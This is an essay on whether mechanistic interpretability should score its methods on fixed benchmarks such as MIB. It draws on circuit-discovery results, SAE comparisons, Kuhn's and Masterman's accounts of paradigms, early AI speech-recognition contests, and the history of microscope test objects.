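Mueller and colleagues used the benchmark to compare existing methods. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which estimate how much each connection matters, and mask optimisation methods, which learn which connections to keep. A common attribution method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of patching every connection without patching them one by one. It does this using the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each small change inside the network. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the estimate over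 several points between the original prompt and its counterfactual.

The suite also scores random circuits, which get a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on the eleven pairs. A useless method should score about the same. If its circuits recover nothing at any size up to half the network, and the complete network recovers everything, the trapezoidal rule gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. One version of EAP-IG scores between 0.00 and 0.22 on the same pairs, so its circuits preserve the behaviour much better than chance. This is useful to know because many papers in the field skip the comparison.

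The competition that Arad and colleagues reported on drew four teams with ten methods, and three teams worked on circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, for example by averaging the scores each one gave to a connection. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, in another paper of the same title, scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections. Yaniv Nikankin and six colleagues noticed that some connections seemed to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. They dropped these connections and also changed how they chose among the rest.

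The results for the sentences about people in shops, on the two smallest models, give a good idea of the whole:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combined methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
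| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner", because the best method seemed to depend on the metric. The stable connections did best on CMD overall and the combined methods did best on CPR, so the disagreement in the worked example also happens in practice.

The best argument for a fixed suite is in the last row. On GPT-2 Small, scoring whole paths ties for the best CMD and comes close to the best CPR. On Qwen-2.5, its CMD is nearly as bad as that of random circuits. GPT-2 Small is a very common choice for this research, and a paper that tested the method only there would have reported a success. The stable connections also did very well on most pairs, but they scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09. A suite that requires several models and tasks exposes failures like these, even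 if nobody cares about the ranking.

EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 and CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 must come from different circuits, so its row in the table doesn't describe a single explanation of the model. A CMD that low requires a curve that stays close to 1, and a curve with an area of 1.85 under it can't do that. The circuits presumably differ because there are two ways to build one from the same importance scores. One way keeps the connections that most favour the right answer, and the other keeps those with the largest effect in either direction.

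The competition offers only limited evidence that the field wants a leaderboard. Two of its organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were on Nikankin's team, and both had worked on MIB. The other two circuit teams submitted results for only three of the eleven pairs. Arad and colleagues note that the missing results may be due to a lack of computing power or time rather than to the methods themselves. They left the leaderboard open for further entries.

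### Sparse autoencoders against raw neurons

The most awkward result for the field came from MIB's other leaderboard, which tests whether a method can find the part of a network's activity that carries a concept chosen in advance. One task uses facts about cities. To test the part that a method has picked out as representing a city's continent, the evaluator copies that activity from a prompt about one city and inserts it while the network processes a prompt about another. The score is the percentage of cases in which the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

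The averages across layers for Llama-3.1 were:

| What the evaluator swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the activity at that point | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Chosen SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Chosen neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |

DAS (distributed alignment search) learns from labelled examples which directions carry the concept. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best and that SAE features did no better than neurons (the raw dimensions of the network's activity). Arad and colleagues' table, which also covers multiple choice and addition, has twelve comparisons of SAE features with neurons. Neurons have the higher average in all twelve, although SAE features are slightly ahead in three when each method's best layer is used instead.

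Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because neurons are hard to interpret and they expected features to be better units. Papers that display well-chosen features could not have tested that expectation. Defenders of SAEs can object that the benchmark names the concept beforehand and supplies labelled examples, whereas SAEs are attractive mainly because they may reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. This objection is fair for the comparison with DAS but weaker for the comparison with neurons, because the evaluators used the same kind of examples to learn which features and which neurons to swap. The result counts against the idea that SAE features are generally better places to intervene than neurons, though it doesn't show that SAEs are useless for discovery.

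One team in the competition then raised the three figures in the last row to 83, 70 and 72 by extending DAS with non-linear functions, which can bend the space of activity as well as rotate it. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any concept, even one the network doesn't represent, because the method itself may learn it during training. A simpler non-linear version scored about the same, so the gain probably doesn't depend on the most flexible part. But that version is still non-linear, and the organisers asked for more checks before anyone treats the gain as a discovery about the model. The warning would be easy to miss on a leaderboard that showed only ranks.

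### A claim that others can dispute

Advocates can treat a benchmark as a public claim about what matters in an explanation, which anyone can inspect and attack, even if they doubt that MIB measures the right thing. Lindsey and colleagues hold that qualitative investigations are the best judge of a method. An outsider can test the individual findings of such an investigation, but the overall judgement that the method is good is harder to dispute, since nobody has written down how much each finding counts. The formula for faithfulness is easier to dispute. Barez and colleagues point out that ratios of this kind can go far above 1 or below 0, and become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. They refer to an alternative, which Fazl Barez helped develop, that stays between 0 and 1.

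If a benchmark is a claim, its authors should be able to withdraw it. Mueller and colleagues want MIB to be a living benchmark, with tasks, models and metrics that can change as the field learns more. This only partly answers the fear that an early test will fix today's ideas in place. Scores are comparable only while the suite stays the same, so each revision breaks the comparison with earlier results until someone runs the old methods again. A benchmark that changed every few months would not show progress any better than separate papers do. Maintainers have to choose how much continuity to give up, and a young field will need to revise its tests more often than a mature one.

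The circuit leaderboard accepts only sets of components and connections from the original network, and these sets should work across many prompts. An attribution graph describes features in a replacement model on one prompt, so nobody could submit one without changing its meaning.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of early leaderboards could accept all this and still think the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that its rapid growth is a reason to start early. They expect first attempts to be imperfect but to show where researchers disagree and what researchers need in practice. If everyone waits, the literature may become "too vast and heterogeneous to organize retroactively".

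They respond to the related worry that methods change too fast by arguing that the general approaches have lasted. Researchers keep inventing new variants of activation patching, steering and circuit discovery, but are unlikely to abandon these approaches altogether. They compare this to software, where tools change but the principles of good coding last. The argument is plausible for rules such as "compare your result with a random baseline". It is less convincing for a suite that specifies particular models and tasks, because those go out of date.

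Lan and colleagues' reply supports shared tests more than it supports rankings. They argue only for minimal guidelines, and their examples of tests that a good study might use include MIB and InterpBench, a collection of networks with planted circuits. But they want any standard to be one consideration among many, because a study that passes a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

Their precedents are also less helpful than they look. One is MIAME, a 2001 standard for reporting microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Others come from clinical medicine and from software for cars and aircraft. Lan and colleagues themselves describe these as established disciplines, so the examples show that standards help once people know roughly what they are doing. None shows a young field that suffered because it waited too long. Disorder is a real risk, but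 so is a poor standard that everyone has already built their work around, and it isn't obvious which would be harder to undo.

### Several measures instead of one

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were asking for more than guidelines. They argue that the field needs concrete protocols and benchmarks if it is to become a "cumulative scientific discipline", and they propose a framework with five dimensions:

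| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | The correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | The share of prompts on which they have a sizeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed or a paraphrase? | How similar the features are when researchers repeat the training |
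| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The performance lost when researchers remove them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help anyone? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it |

Barez and colleagues want researchers to define the behaviour and the baselines first, run the method under varied conditions, and report all five dimensions along with the failures. This would address several of the complaints about summary numbers. For instance, the tanh penalty that misled Anthropic's team improved two standard measures while making features harder to interpret, and a test of human interpretability should have detected that.

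*CircuitKIT* similarly provides six measures for a circuit, including whether it works in isolation and whether the discovery procedure finds it again on a fresh sample of data. The toolkit also does not report a faithfulness score when the denominator of the ratio is close to zero, because the result would be huge and meaningless.

Adding measures makes methods harder to rank. If one method is more stable and another more complete, somebody has to decide how much each quality matters before ranking them, and the framework doesn't provide those weights. Barez and colleagues offer it as a starting point and concede that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that studies with human participants are slow and expensive. The framework would produce separate results on each measure rather than an overall ranking, and most critics of early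 leaderboards would probably have few objections to it.

### The ground-truth dilemma

Adding more measures can't make up for the lack of known correct answers. Researchers don't know which algorithm a network has learned when they train it in the ordinary way. They can plant a known circuit in a network instead, but then the training may be unrealistic, or the algorithm may be one that no network would have learned by itself.

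The argument for InterpBench, which has 86 networks with planted circuits, is that researchers can check an explanation against the planted circuit, instead of having to think of every way it could be false, as they must with an ordinary network. The only remaining question is whether the networks are realistic enough. Researchers can address that by building better ones, and they can extend the idea to other tools, such as methods for finding features.

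More cautious researchers also value networks with planted circuits, but they don't trust a method just because it scores well on them. When developers raise a model's score on an exam-style benchmark, the model can answer more questions, which is at least part of what they wanted. But a higher score on planted circuits matters only if the method also works on other networks.

MIB uses both kinds of network, and its results give some support to this caution. On the planted circuit, where a higher score is better and random circuits get 0.44, the five attribution methods that Arad and colleagues list score between 0.71 and 0.81. The version of EAP-IG in the table of results above scores lowest of the five, although it is among the best by CMD on the ordinary networks. A version of EAP that replaces activity with its average scores higher on the planted circuit, at 0.78, but has a much worse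 CMD on GPT-2, at 0.29 compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. The evaluation method may explain this, since the evaluators always replace activity with counterfactual values, which puts a method designed around averages at a disadvantage. One planted network is also little evidence. Still, the methods rank differently on the two kinds of network, and the competition's results include no scores on the planted circuit for any of the new entries.

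Planted circuits may be most useful for checking the metrics. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports such a check on tasks from InterpBench. The researchers ran four circuit-finding methods, with 30 random seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed, which produced many candidate circuits from each method. They then compared candidates of the same size from the same method. In some comparisons, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score, so a researcher choosing by that score would have discarded a better circuit the method had already found. Changing the substitute activity used in the evaluation changed how often this happened, even though the candidates stayed the same.

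This is a serious problem for MIB's circuit leaderboard, because both CPR and CMD depend on faithfulness, and on the four ordinary models there is nothing else to check them against. It also affects case studies that rely on the same kind of measurement. But the researchers discovered it by running a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which is the sort of work that should wait, according to the strong version of the objection.

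## Whether a field without a paradigm should do without scores

The strong version of the objection is that interpretability has no paradigm yet, so researchers should wait to score its methods. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described how fields behave before they have a paradigm, but he did not advise them to stay that way, and his history contains evidence for both sides.

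### Electricity before Franklin

In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn defines a paradigm as a past achievement that a community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for its further work. It must be impressive enough to win people over from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before Newton, several schools had their own theories of light, and each stressed the phenomena that its theory explained best. Every author had to build the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to study nature. Kuhn considers these writers scientists, but calls the net result of their work "something less than science".

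His main example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of it as important experimenters. One group thought attraction was fundamental, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but did no better with conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

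Kuhn argues that without a theory for judging which facts matter, they all seem equally relevant, so people collect whatever is close at hand. They also leave out details that later turn out to be important. For example, almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

The theorists who treated electricity as a fluid gave the field a paradigm. Several of them tried to bottle the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then persuaded most other electricians to accept his theory, although the theory could not fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. By about 1780, electricians could take the foundations of their subject for granted.

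This history gives little support for waiting. Kuhn thought people could make important discoveries without a paradigm, but that research was much more effective with one, and Olah and colleagues themselves say that lacking one is not desirable. The electricians made progress when some of them committed to a partial theory and pursued it as far as they could. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." An advocate of leaderboards could say the same of an imperfect benchmark, since people can at least find out what is wrong with it.

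Kuhn's account of measurement is more useful to the critics. Electricians who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Charles Coulomb found his law with an apparatus that measured the force between point charges, and its design depended on the earlier idea that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Fisher, in *Kuhn and Measurement*, quotes a 1961 essay in which Kuhn says that scientists often can't get numbers that fit a theory well until they know which numbers to look for. Measurement does sometimes come before theory, as with Balmer's formula for the hydrogen lines. And as Kuhn tells it, the pan-balance measurements were uninformative but did no harm, so early scores are harmful only if people believe them.

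### What Kuhn changed in 1969

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two meanings. In a 1969 postscript, he separated two of them. The broad one covers everything the members of a scientific community share, including equations, models and values. The narrow one is the exemplar, a solved problem that shows people how to do the work. Physics students learn from the inclined plane and the pendulum, and from instruments such as the calorimeter. A student who can recite *f* = *ma* still needs such examples to learn to identify the forces in an unfamiliar situation.

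The postscript also weakens the inference from "no paradigm" to "no scores". Kuhn now accepted that the rival schools of a young field have paradigms too. As the field matures, it gains a different kind of paradigm, one that gives researchers puzzles, clues to solving them, and confidence that a skilled person will succeed. Researchers also don't have to agree about fundamentals. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists shared the laws that govern the proportions in which elements combine, but they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist.

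Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position, and they certainly disagree about fundamentals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them, and treats the features of sparse autoencoders as only one interpretation of what a feature is.

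They also distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the model's intermediate steps. If the explanation implies activations *sᵢ* at layer *i*, and the model's real activations there are *xᵢ*, then *sᵢ* should be close to *xᵢ* at every layer. The circuit scores in *MIB* depend only on the model's output, so they are closer to the behavioural meaning.

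Yet researchers also share a good deal, as a comparison with Kuhn's list shows:

| What a community shares | Kuhn's examples | Closest equivalent in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | *f* = *ma*, Ohm's law | Very few. The formula for a sparse autoencoder is common, but people disagree about what its terms represent |
| Models | Gas molecules as tiny billiard balls | Superposition, in which concepts share neurons |
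| Values | Predictions should be accurate | Explanations should survive interventions |
| Exemplars | The inclined plane, the pendulum | The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, the curve detectors, the network that learned modular addition |

Kuhn warns that people can share a value and apply it differently. This has happened in interpretability, where the circuit for Mary and John looked good under one kind of intervention and much weaker under another. The chemists were better off, because they used the same combining weights even though they disagreed about atoms. Interpretability researchers have common tools, but they can't yet count on those tools to give the same result.

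### No paradigm or too many

The philosopher Margaret Masterman thought that Kuhn had treated two different situations as one, as she explained in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, her chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In the first, people are just starting to think about some part of the world, there is no paradigm, and the work is hard to tell apart from philosophy. In the second, a field has too many paradigms. Each technique defines its own subfield, where researchers solve puzzles and may develop quite advanced technology. But each subfield is much narrower than the subject people want to understand, and the techniques define the subject's basic terms in conflicting ways, so arguments about fundamentals continue and progress within subfields does not accumulate. Masterman put the psychology, social science and information science of her day in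 this second group.

Masterman's description of a field with several paradigms fits interpretability in 2026 well. Researchers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, steering and attribution graphs use different methods and judge success differently. Masterman also thought that a paradigm begins as a practical trick, together with the insight that the trick applies to the subject. It can be as simple as a single piece of apparatus. By that standard, activation patching and the sparse autoencoder are both paradigms.

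So whether the field should have leaderboards depends on what they compare. A field with no paradigm has nothing definite to score, but in a field with several, researchers who use the same technique may already agree well enough to compare versions of it, such as two methods that look for the same kind of circuit. Comparing different techniques is harder, because researchers first have to agree on a task that every technique should do. MIB's second leaderboard uses such a task, scoring sparse autoencoders, neurons and DAS on how well they find a concept named in advance.

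Masterman also worried that normal science can start too soon, when scientists follow a fashion and copy one another without checking that the paradigm suits their subject. She thought computers made this worse by giving a false impression of efficiency. She expected, or at least hoped, that such work would eventually collapse.

A leaderboard score that researchers fix too early could preserve a mistaken picture. Every entry on MIB's circuit leaderboard, for example, relies on the assumption that a subset of a network's components and connections is a good way to explain a behaviour. If that assumption is poor, entrants could improve their scores for years without noticing.

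### The contest that changed AI research

The lack of a paradigm could also be a reason to use scores, because rival schools that can't settle their differences by argument might settle them with a test they all accept. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that roughly this happened in AI, drawing on archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers.

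From the 1950s to the 1980s, they argue, AI was a proto-science of competing schools. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to imitate human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks inspired by the brain. The schools had no common standard for choosing between these approaches, and most of them demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, where success was little guide to performance on harder ones.

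The US defence research agency DARPA gave leading researchers large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to one history that Koch and Peterson quote, they looked for signs of nervousness in the speakers and watched how other grantees reacted. AI researchers were therefore still judged without formal scores, but their reputation and confidence could count for more.

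After funding collapsed in the 1980s, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not seen, and the most accurate would win the grant. In the first contest, in 1987, Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical one, a hidden Markov model. The statistical system won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, it won decisively.

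The metric was crude because it ignored grammar and meaning and counted every word as equally important. But it let researchers choose between two approaches after years of debate had not settled the matter, and similar competitions spread to other parts of AI. Koch and Peterson compare the small, steady gains on the resulting leaderboards to Kuhn's normal science. Hardt says that benchmarks in general "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", which is a reason to be wary of any purely theoretical argument that they can't work.

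Still, a benchmark poses an unsolved problem, so it is not an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, which is a problem already solved. People change their minds when somebody does strikingly well on a benchmark. The ImageNet collection of labelled photographs had existed for about three years when the neural network AlexNet won its 2012 competition, with an error rate over ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. AlexNet was close in design to a network from 1989, but much larger. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning that began to lift only after striking results on a benchmark the community understood. MIB has not yet produced a result like that, and its first competition had no clear winner among circuit methods.

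### Whether interpretability could repeat it

Interpretability lacks several things that helped the speech contests. Both camps already agreed that a speech recogniser should get the words right, and anyone could check a transcript against the recording. Kuhn thought rival schools often lack this kind of agreement. Scientists learn their theories, methods and standards together, so each school tends to do well by its own criteria and badly by its opponents'. MIB's circuit leaderboard can't settle whether attribution graphs are better than circuits made from a network's own components, because nobody can enter an attribution graph.

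DARPA could also make people take part. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that it had the authority and resources to make its contests the norm. The competition that used MIB had no comparable power and attracted four teams.

A more basic difference is that the contests let AI researchers set aside the question that had divided them, what intelligence is, and ask instead which system makes fewer errors. This worked because accurate transcripts are useful even if nobody understands how a system produced them. Interpretability researchers can't so easily replace their question with a score, because their field exists to find out what happens inside a network.

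The timing of the contests mattered too. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but computers were then too slow, and digital data too scarce, to train large ones. A contest held twenty years earlier might well have favoured the hand-written rules. That result would have been accurate for the systems of the day but a poor guide to which approach deserved more work. The history of AI shows that a shared test can organise a divided field, but not that an earlier test would have been better.

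### Exploratory experiments have their own discipline

Researchers who put off scoring still need some way to tell good work from bad. Since the 1990s, several historians and philosophers of science have argued that experiments can be highly systematic even without a theory to test. This suggests that such work can be judged, even though Kuhn described early fact-gathering as nearly random.

Friedrich Steinle's *Entering New Fields* (1997) examines the experiments André-Marie Ampère ran in 1820, after Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a compass needle. No existing theory explained this. Ampère moved the needle and the wire into many positions. He suspected that the Earth's magnetism was interfering, so he built an instrument that cancelled its effect, and found that the needle then settled at right angles to the wire. To say which way it turned, he needed a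 new concept, the left and right of a current. He defined these by imagining a person lying along the wire, facing the needle, with the current running from feet to head. The needle's north pole always turned towards that person's left.

Steinle drew general rules from such cases. The experimenter varies many conditions, works out which are indispensable and which only modify the effect, looks for stable regularities, and finds concepts in which to state them. The aim is a simple arrangement that contains only what is necessary. Steinle later made a similar case about Charles Du Fay, one of the rival electricians on Kuhn's list, who worked systematically but was not testing a theory he already held. In 1733 Du Fay found that rubbed resin attracted a gold leaf that rubbed glass had repelled. He tested many other materials and concluded that there were two kinds of electricity.

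Richard Burian found the same kind of discipline in biology. In the 1940s Jean Brachet used dyes to find out where cells keep RNA, before anyone knew what it was for. A dye can stain the wrong substance, so he treated some samples with an enzyme that destroys RNA and checked that the colour disappeared. He found that cells that make a lot of protein are rich in RNA, which became an important clue to what RNA does.

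Laura Franklin added in 2005 that exploration is more efficient with instruments that measure many things at once. With a microarray, for example, a biologist can see which genes change their activity without first choosing a few to test. Sparse autoencoders give interpretability researchers a similar instrument. Biologists also adopted the MIAME reporting standard for microarrays, so exploratory work and common standards can evidently coexist.

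These cases support the mild version of the objection. Ampère and Brachet could not have ranked their methods on a fixed suite of tests, because they were still finding out what there was to measure. But at every step they tested their results in ways that could have proved them wrong. A researcher who claims to be exempt from leaderboards should likewise be ready to show which conditions they varied, which turned out not to matter, and what else could have produced the pattern.

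### When the exemption should end

Olah and Jermyn expect numbers to become more important as a field matures. But they don't say how to tell when it is mature enough, so researchers could go on calling the field young indefinitely. Early AI shows the risk of waiting. McCarthy called for more rigorous evaluation in 1984, nearly thirty years after the field began, and in 1988 two other researchers published a manifesto on how to do it. Koch and Peterson write that by then it was too late to prevent the collapse in funding.

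Kuhn's signs of a mature field include specialist journals, societies, and short articles that only colleagues can follow. These are not much help now because, as he noted, they later became prestigious in their own right, and AI researchers write short technical papers whatever the state of their subfield. A better sign, also from Kuhn, is that people stop arguing about fundamentals in every major work. Interpretability has not reached that point, because its researchers still have to explain what they mean by a feature. But the example of the chemists shows that researchers can measure something reliably before they settle every such question.

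It would be more useful to check whether the scores themselves have become trustworthy. Three results would count in their favour:

- On networks with planted circuits, better circuits reliably get better scores. At present a worse circuit sometimes scores higher.
- Rankings stay much the same when researchers change choices that should not matter, such as the substitute activity.
- Teams with different methods make the same predictions about new interventions, and the predictions come true.

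Scoring predictions about interventions could be fair to rival schools, as counting correct words was. Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Researchers who disagree about features could all write down such predictions before the experiment. A team that works with attribution graphs could take part as easily as one that works with attention heads, although the organisers would still have to choose which interventions to test.

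These signs need not appear across the whole field at once. If Masterman's description is right, methods for finding circuits might be ready for comparison years before anyone agrees on how to score features. The exemption would then end one task at a time, and ranking circuit-finding methods would not commit anyone to a ranking for the whole field.

The strong version of the objection faces a difficulty, because if everyone waited for a paradigm before building fixed suites, nobody would have the evidence to decide when to stop waiting.

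## Whether early biology worked without scored comparison

Biology seems to have matured without scores, and critics of early leaderboards often cite it. Olah and colleagues recall that microscopes languished for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* in 1665 with the first picture of a cell. They use this example to reassure researchers who worry that interpretability is too qualitative to be science, since Hooke's discovery was qualitative too.

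This is accurate, but biologists had no theory of cells until 1838–39. Before then, many good observers saw structures that were not there. From the 1820s, microscopists compared their instruments on standard objects.

### From cork to the cell theory

In the passage of *Micrographia* reprinted in *Quantitative biology of single neurons*, Hooke describes a very thin slice of cork as "all perforated and porous" and calls the pores cells. He counted about 60 in an eighteenth of an inch, or 1,080 to the inch, and calculated that a cubic inch of cork must hold more than 1.2 billion. This supports Olah and Jermyn's remark that people can count cells once they recognise them. But the count did not help Hooke find out what cells were. He saw similar pores in other plants, but had no reason to think that animals were built the same way.

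In the 1690s Hooke complained that, apart from the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, people used microscopes only for "diversion and pastime". Historians disagree about how far microscopy then declined. According to *The unseen world*, reports of tiny human figures crouching in semen damaged its credibility, and in the 1750s Linnaeus put all microbes in a single genus, which he named Chaos. Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, argues that serious medical work continued but became less visible, and that poor lenses were not the main obstacle. Foland could make out bacteria with some of the eighteenth-century microscopes in an Oxford museum. In the 1780s a Russian doctor, Daniel Samoilowits, reported microbes in plague patients, but without a germ theory this changed little. If Foland is right, microscopists lacked concepts more than they lacked clear images, as critics of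 leaderboards would expect.

Matthias Schleiden and his friend Theodor Schwann didn't need a ranking of methods to develop cell theory. Schleiden wrote about plants in 1838, and Schwann extended the idea to animals. According to *The Kantian account of mechanical explanation of natural ends*, Schwann held that all the organic parts of plants and animals develop on one common principle, the cell, and suggested the name "cell theory".

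Schleiden and Schwann were wrong about where cells come from. Schwann thought that cells form in a fluid much as crystals do. *A Short History of Plant Light Microscopy* traces Schleiden's version to the endosperm of palm seeds, the tissue that feeds the embryo. Nuclei there divide freely before walls form between them, and Schleiden concluded that every new cell forms around a free-floating nucleus. Baker's *The Cell-theory* describes two large camps in the first half of the nineteenth century, one of which believed that new cells arise outside existing cells and the other that they grow from small rudiments inside them. Biologists later established that cells multiply by division.

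Olah and colleagues mention Schwann's mistake to show that a bold claim can be worth stating even if it turns out false. Schleiden's mistake is more relevant to case studies, because he described something real in one tissue and then generalised from it. Ranking microscopes would not have prevented this, because he needed to look at more tissues.

### The globules

Other errors had more to do with the instruments. In 1817 the surgeon Everard Home told the Royal Society that a muscle filament is a string of blood globules. In 1823 Henri Milne-Edwards described all animal tissues as made of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Several leading French anatomists agreed.

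The usual explanation is that the globules were optical illusions. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, explains how they could arise. A simple lens focuses different colours at different distances, and rays from its edge differently from rays near its middle, which blurs the image. Makers reduced the blur by putting a small opening behind the lens to block the outer rays, but this also reduced the detail the lens could show. Small structures then appeared as round spots because of diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening.

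Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant who worked on microscopes in his spare time, found how to combine lenses so that these errors stayed small at high magnification. In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin reported in *Notice of some microscopic observations of the blood and animal tissues* that tissue had fibres where others had seen globules, and that red blood cells are discs hollowed on both sides. Bracegirdle later photographed a modern slide of muscle through Lister's 1826 microscope, and the muscle's cross-stripes are easy to see.

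But better lenses may be only part of the explanation. Foland examined beef tendon through a microscope of the same make as Milne-Edwards's and saw fibres without globules. This is weak evidence, since old lenses deteriorate and a modern observer knows what to expect, but it suggests that Milne-Edwards's expectations mattered as well as his lenses. The surgeon Frederic Skey proposed another cause in *On the Elementary Structure of the Muscular Fibre* (1837). He argued that the cross-stripes on a muscle fibre dent the filaments beneath, which can make a smooth thread look like a row of beads. He checked cod and haddock, whose stripes are very fine, and found no beads.

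Skey also tested Home's claim that blood globules form part of muscle filaments by putting blood and muscle under the microscope together and comparing their sizes. A globule was about a twelfth as wide as a muscle fibre, which was about 1/400 of an inch wide, so the globule measured about 1/4,800 of an inch. He estimated that about 40 filaments fitted side by side across the same fibre, which made each one about 1/16,000 of an inch wide. A globule was therefore more than three times as wide as a filament. A little blurring from the microscope would not have ruined the comparison, because it would have affected both.

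The globules are a problem for the signal of structure, the standard by which Olah and Jermyn count Hooke's cells as real, because they also formed a regular pattern that many skilled people saw. A defender of the standard can reply that a row of dots is far simpler than Hooke's honeycomb, and that finding the same dots in every tissue should have been a warning, since a pattern that never changes with the specimen may well come from the instrument. That is a good reply, but observers at the time could take the sameness to mean they had discovered the common building block of living things. Dröscher (2026) notes that people often trace the comparison of cells to bricks back to the globule theory. To tell whether the pattern came from the tissue or the instrument, observers needed some independent way to check the microscope.

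### Butterfly scales and ruled glass

According to Foland's summary of the historian Jutta Schickore's work, the main problem for eighteenth-century microscope users was whether they could trust their instruments and their ways of preparing specimens. In the year of Hodgkin and Lister's paper, the physician C. R. Goring published a practical way to check the instruments. *Test Objects*, a collector's history, reports that his list included the wing scales of the cabbage white butterfly, the hair of a bat and the foot of a bluebottle. Each had fine details that only a good lens would show clearly. Goring stressed that resolution, the ability to separate fine details, matters far more than magnification, because enlarging a blurred image doesn't make it sharper.

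Slide makers were soon selling sets of these objects, and microscopists came to prefer diatoms, single-celled algae with finely patterned shells. But Abbott, in *Nobert's Test Plate, Mollee's Diatom Type Slide, and Modern Microscopes*, reported in 1869 that one species could have from 34 to 80 lines in a thousandth of an inch, depending on where it came from. A microscopist who resolved the lines on an easy specimen had therefore not necessarily done as well as one who failed on a hard specimen.

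Friedrich Nobert, an instrument maker in Pomerania, replaced the shells with glass plates, on which he ruled bands of parallel lines, each band finer than the last. The plates most used in 1869 had 19 bands, from 11,240 to 112,668 lines per inch, so the closest lines were about 0.23 micrometres apart. A lens's score was the finest band in which an observer could separate the lines.

The known spacing also gave observers a way to catch illusions. Microscopes could show false lines, so users had to count the lines they saw. In a band 1/2,000 of an inch wide, 46 lines have 45 gaps, which makes 90,000 to the inch. An observer who counted one line too many or too few would get 92,000 or 88,000. Nobody had been able to check the globules this way, because nobody knew in advance how a muscle was built.

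These plates were in effect a fixed test suite for lenses, with a task, a metric and objects that stayed roughly the same, and people used them to compare makers. Abbott described a trial on a new plate in which dry lenses by English makers separated the lines clearly only as far as the 12th band. Immersion lenses, which have a film of water between the lens and the slide, reached the 15th. They came from makers in Paris and Munich and from Nobert, who also made the plates. Continental makers had begun to say openly that the English no longer led the field.

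The scores were less objective than they looked. Some diatoms show their finest markings only when lit from a particular angle, so a result depended on the observer's skill as well as the lens. The botanists Carl Nägeli and Simon Schwendener pointed out that no machine could rule two identical plates. Nobody kept an official table of results either, so the tests were closer to a shared benchmark than to a leaderboard.

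It is harder to establish whether the tests drove improvement. Between the mid-1820s and the end of the century, the finest detail that microscopes could separate shrank about tenfold. The microscopist T. F. Smith wrote in 1889 that work on diatoms had played an important part in the development of the modern lens. The trial that Abbott described also showed English makers the advantage of immersion, which they had largely ignored. But Lister's advance came from a discovery about how lenses focus light, and Bracegirdle describes it without giving test objects any role.

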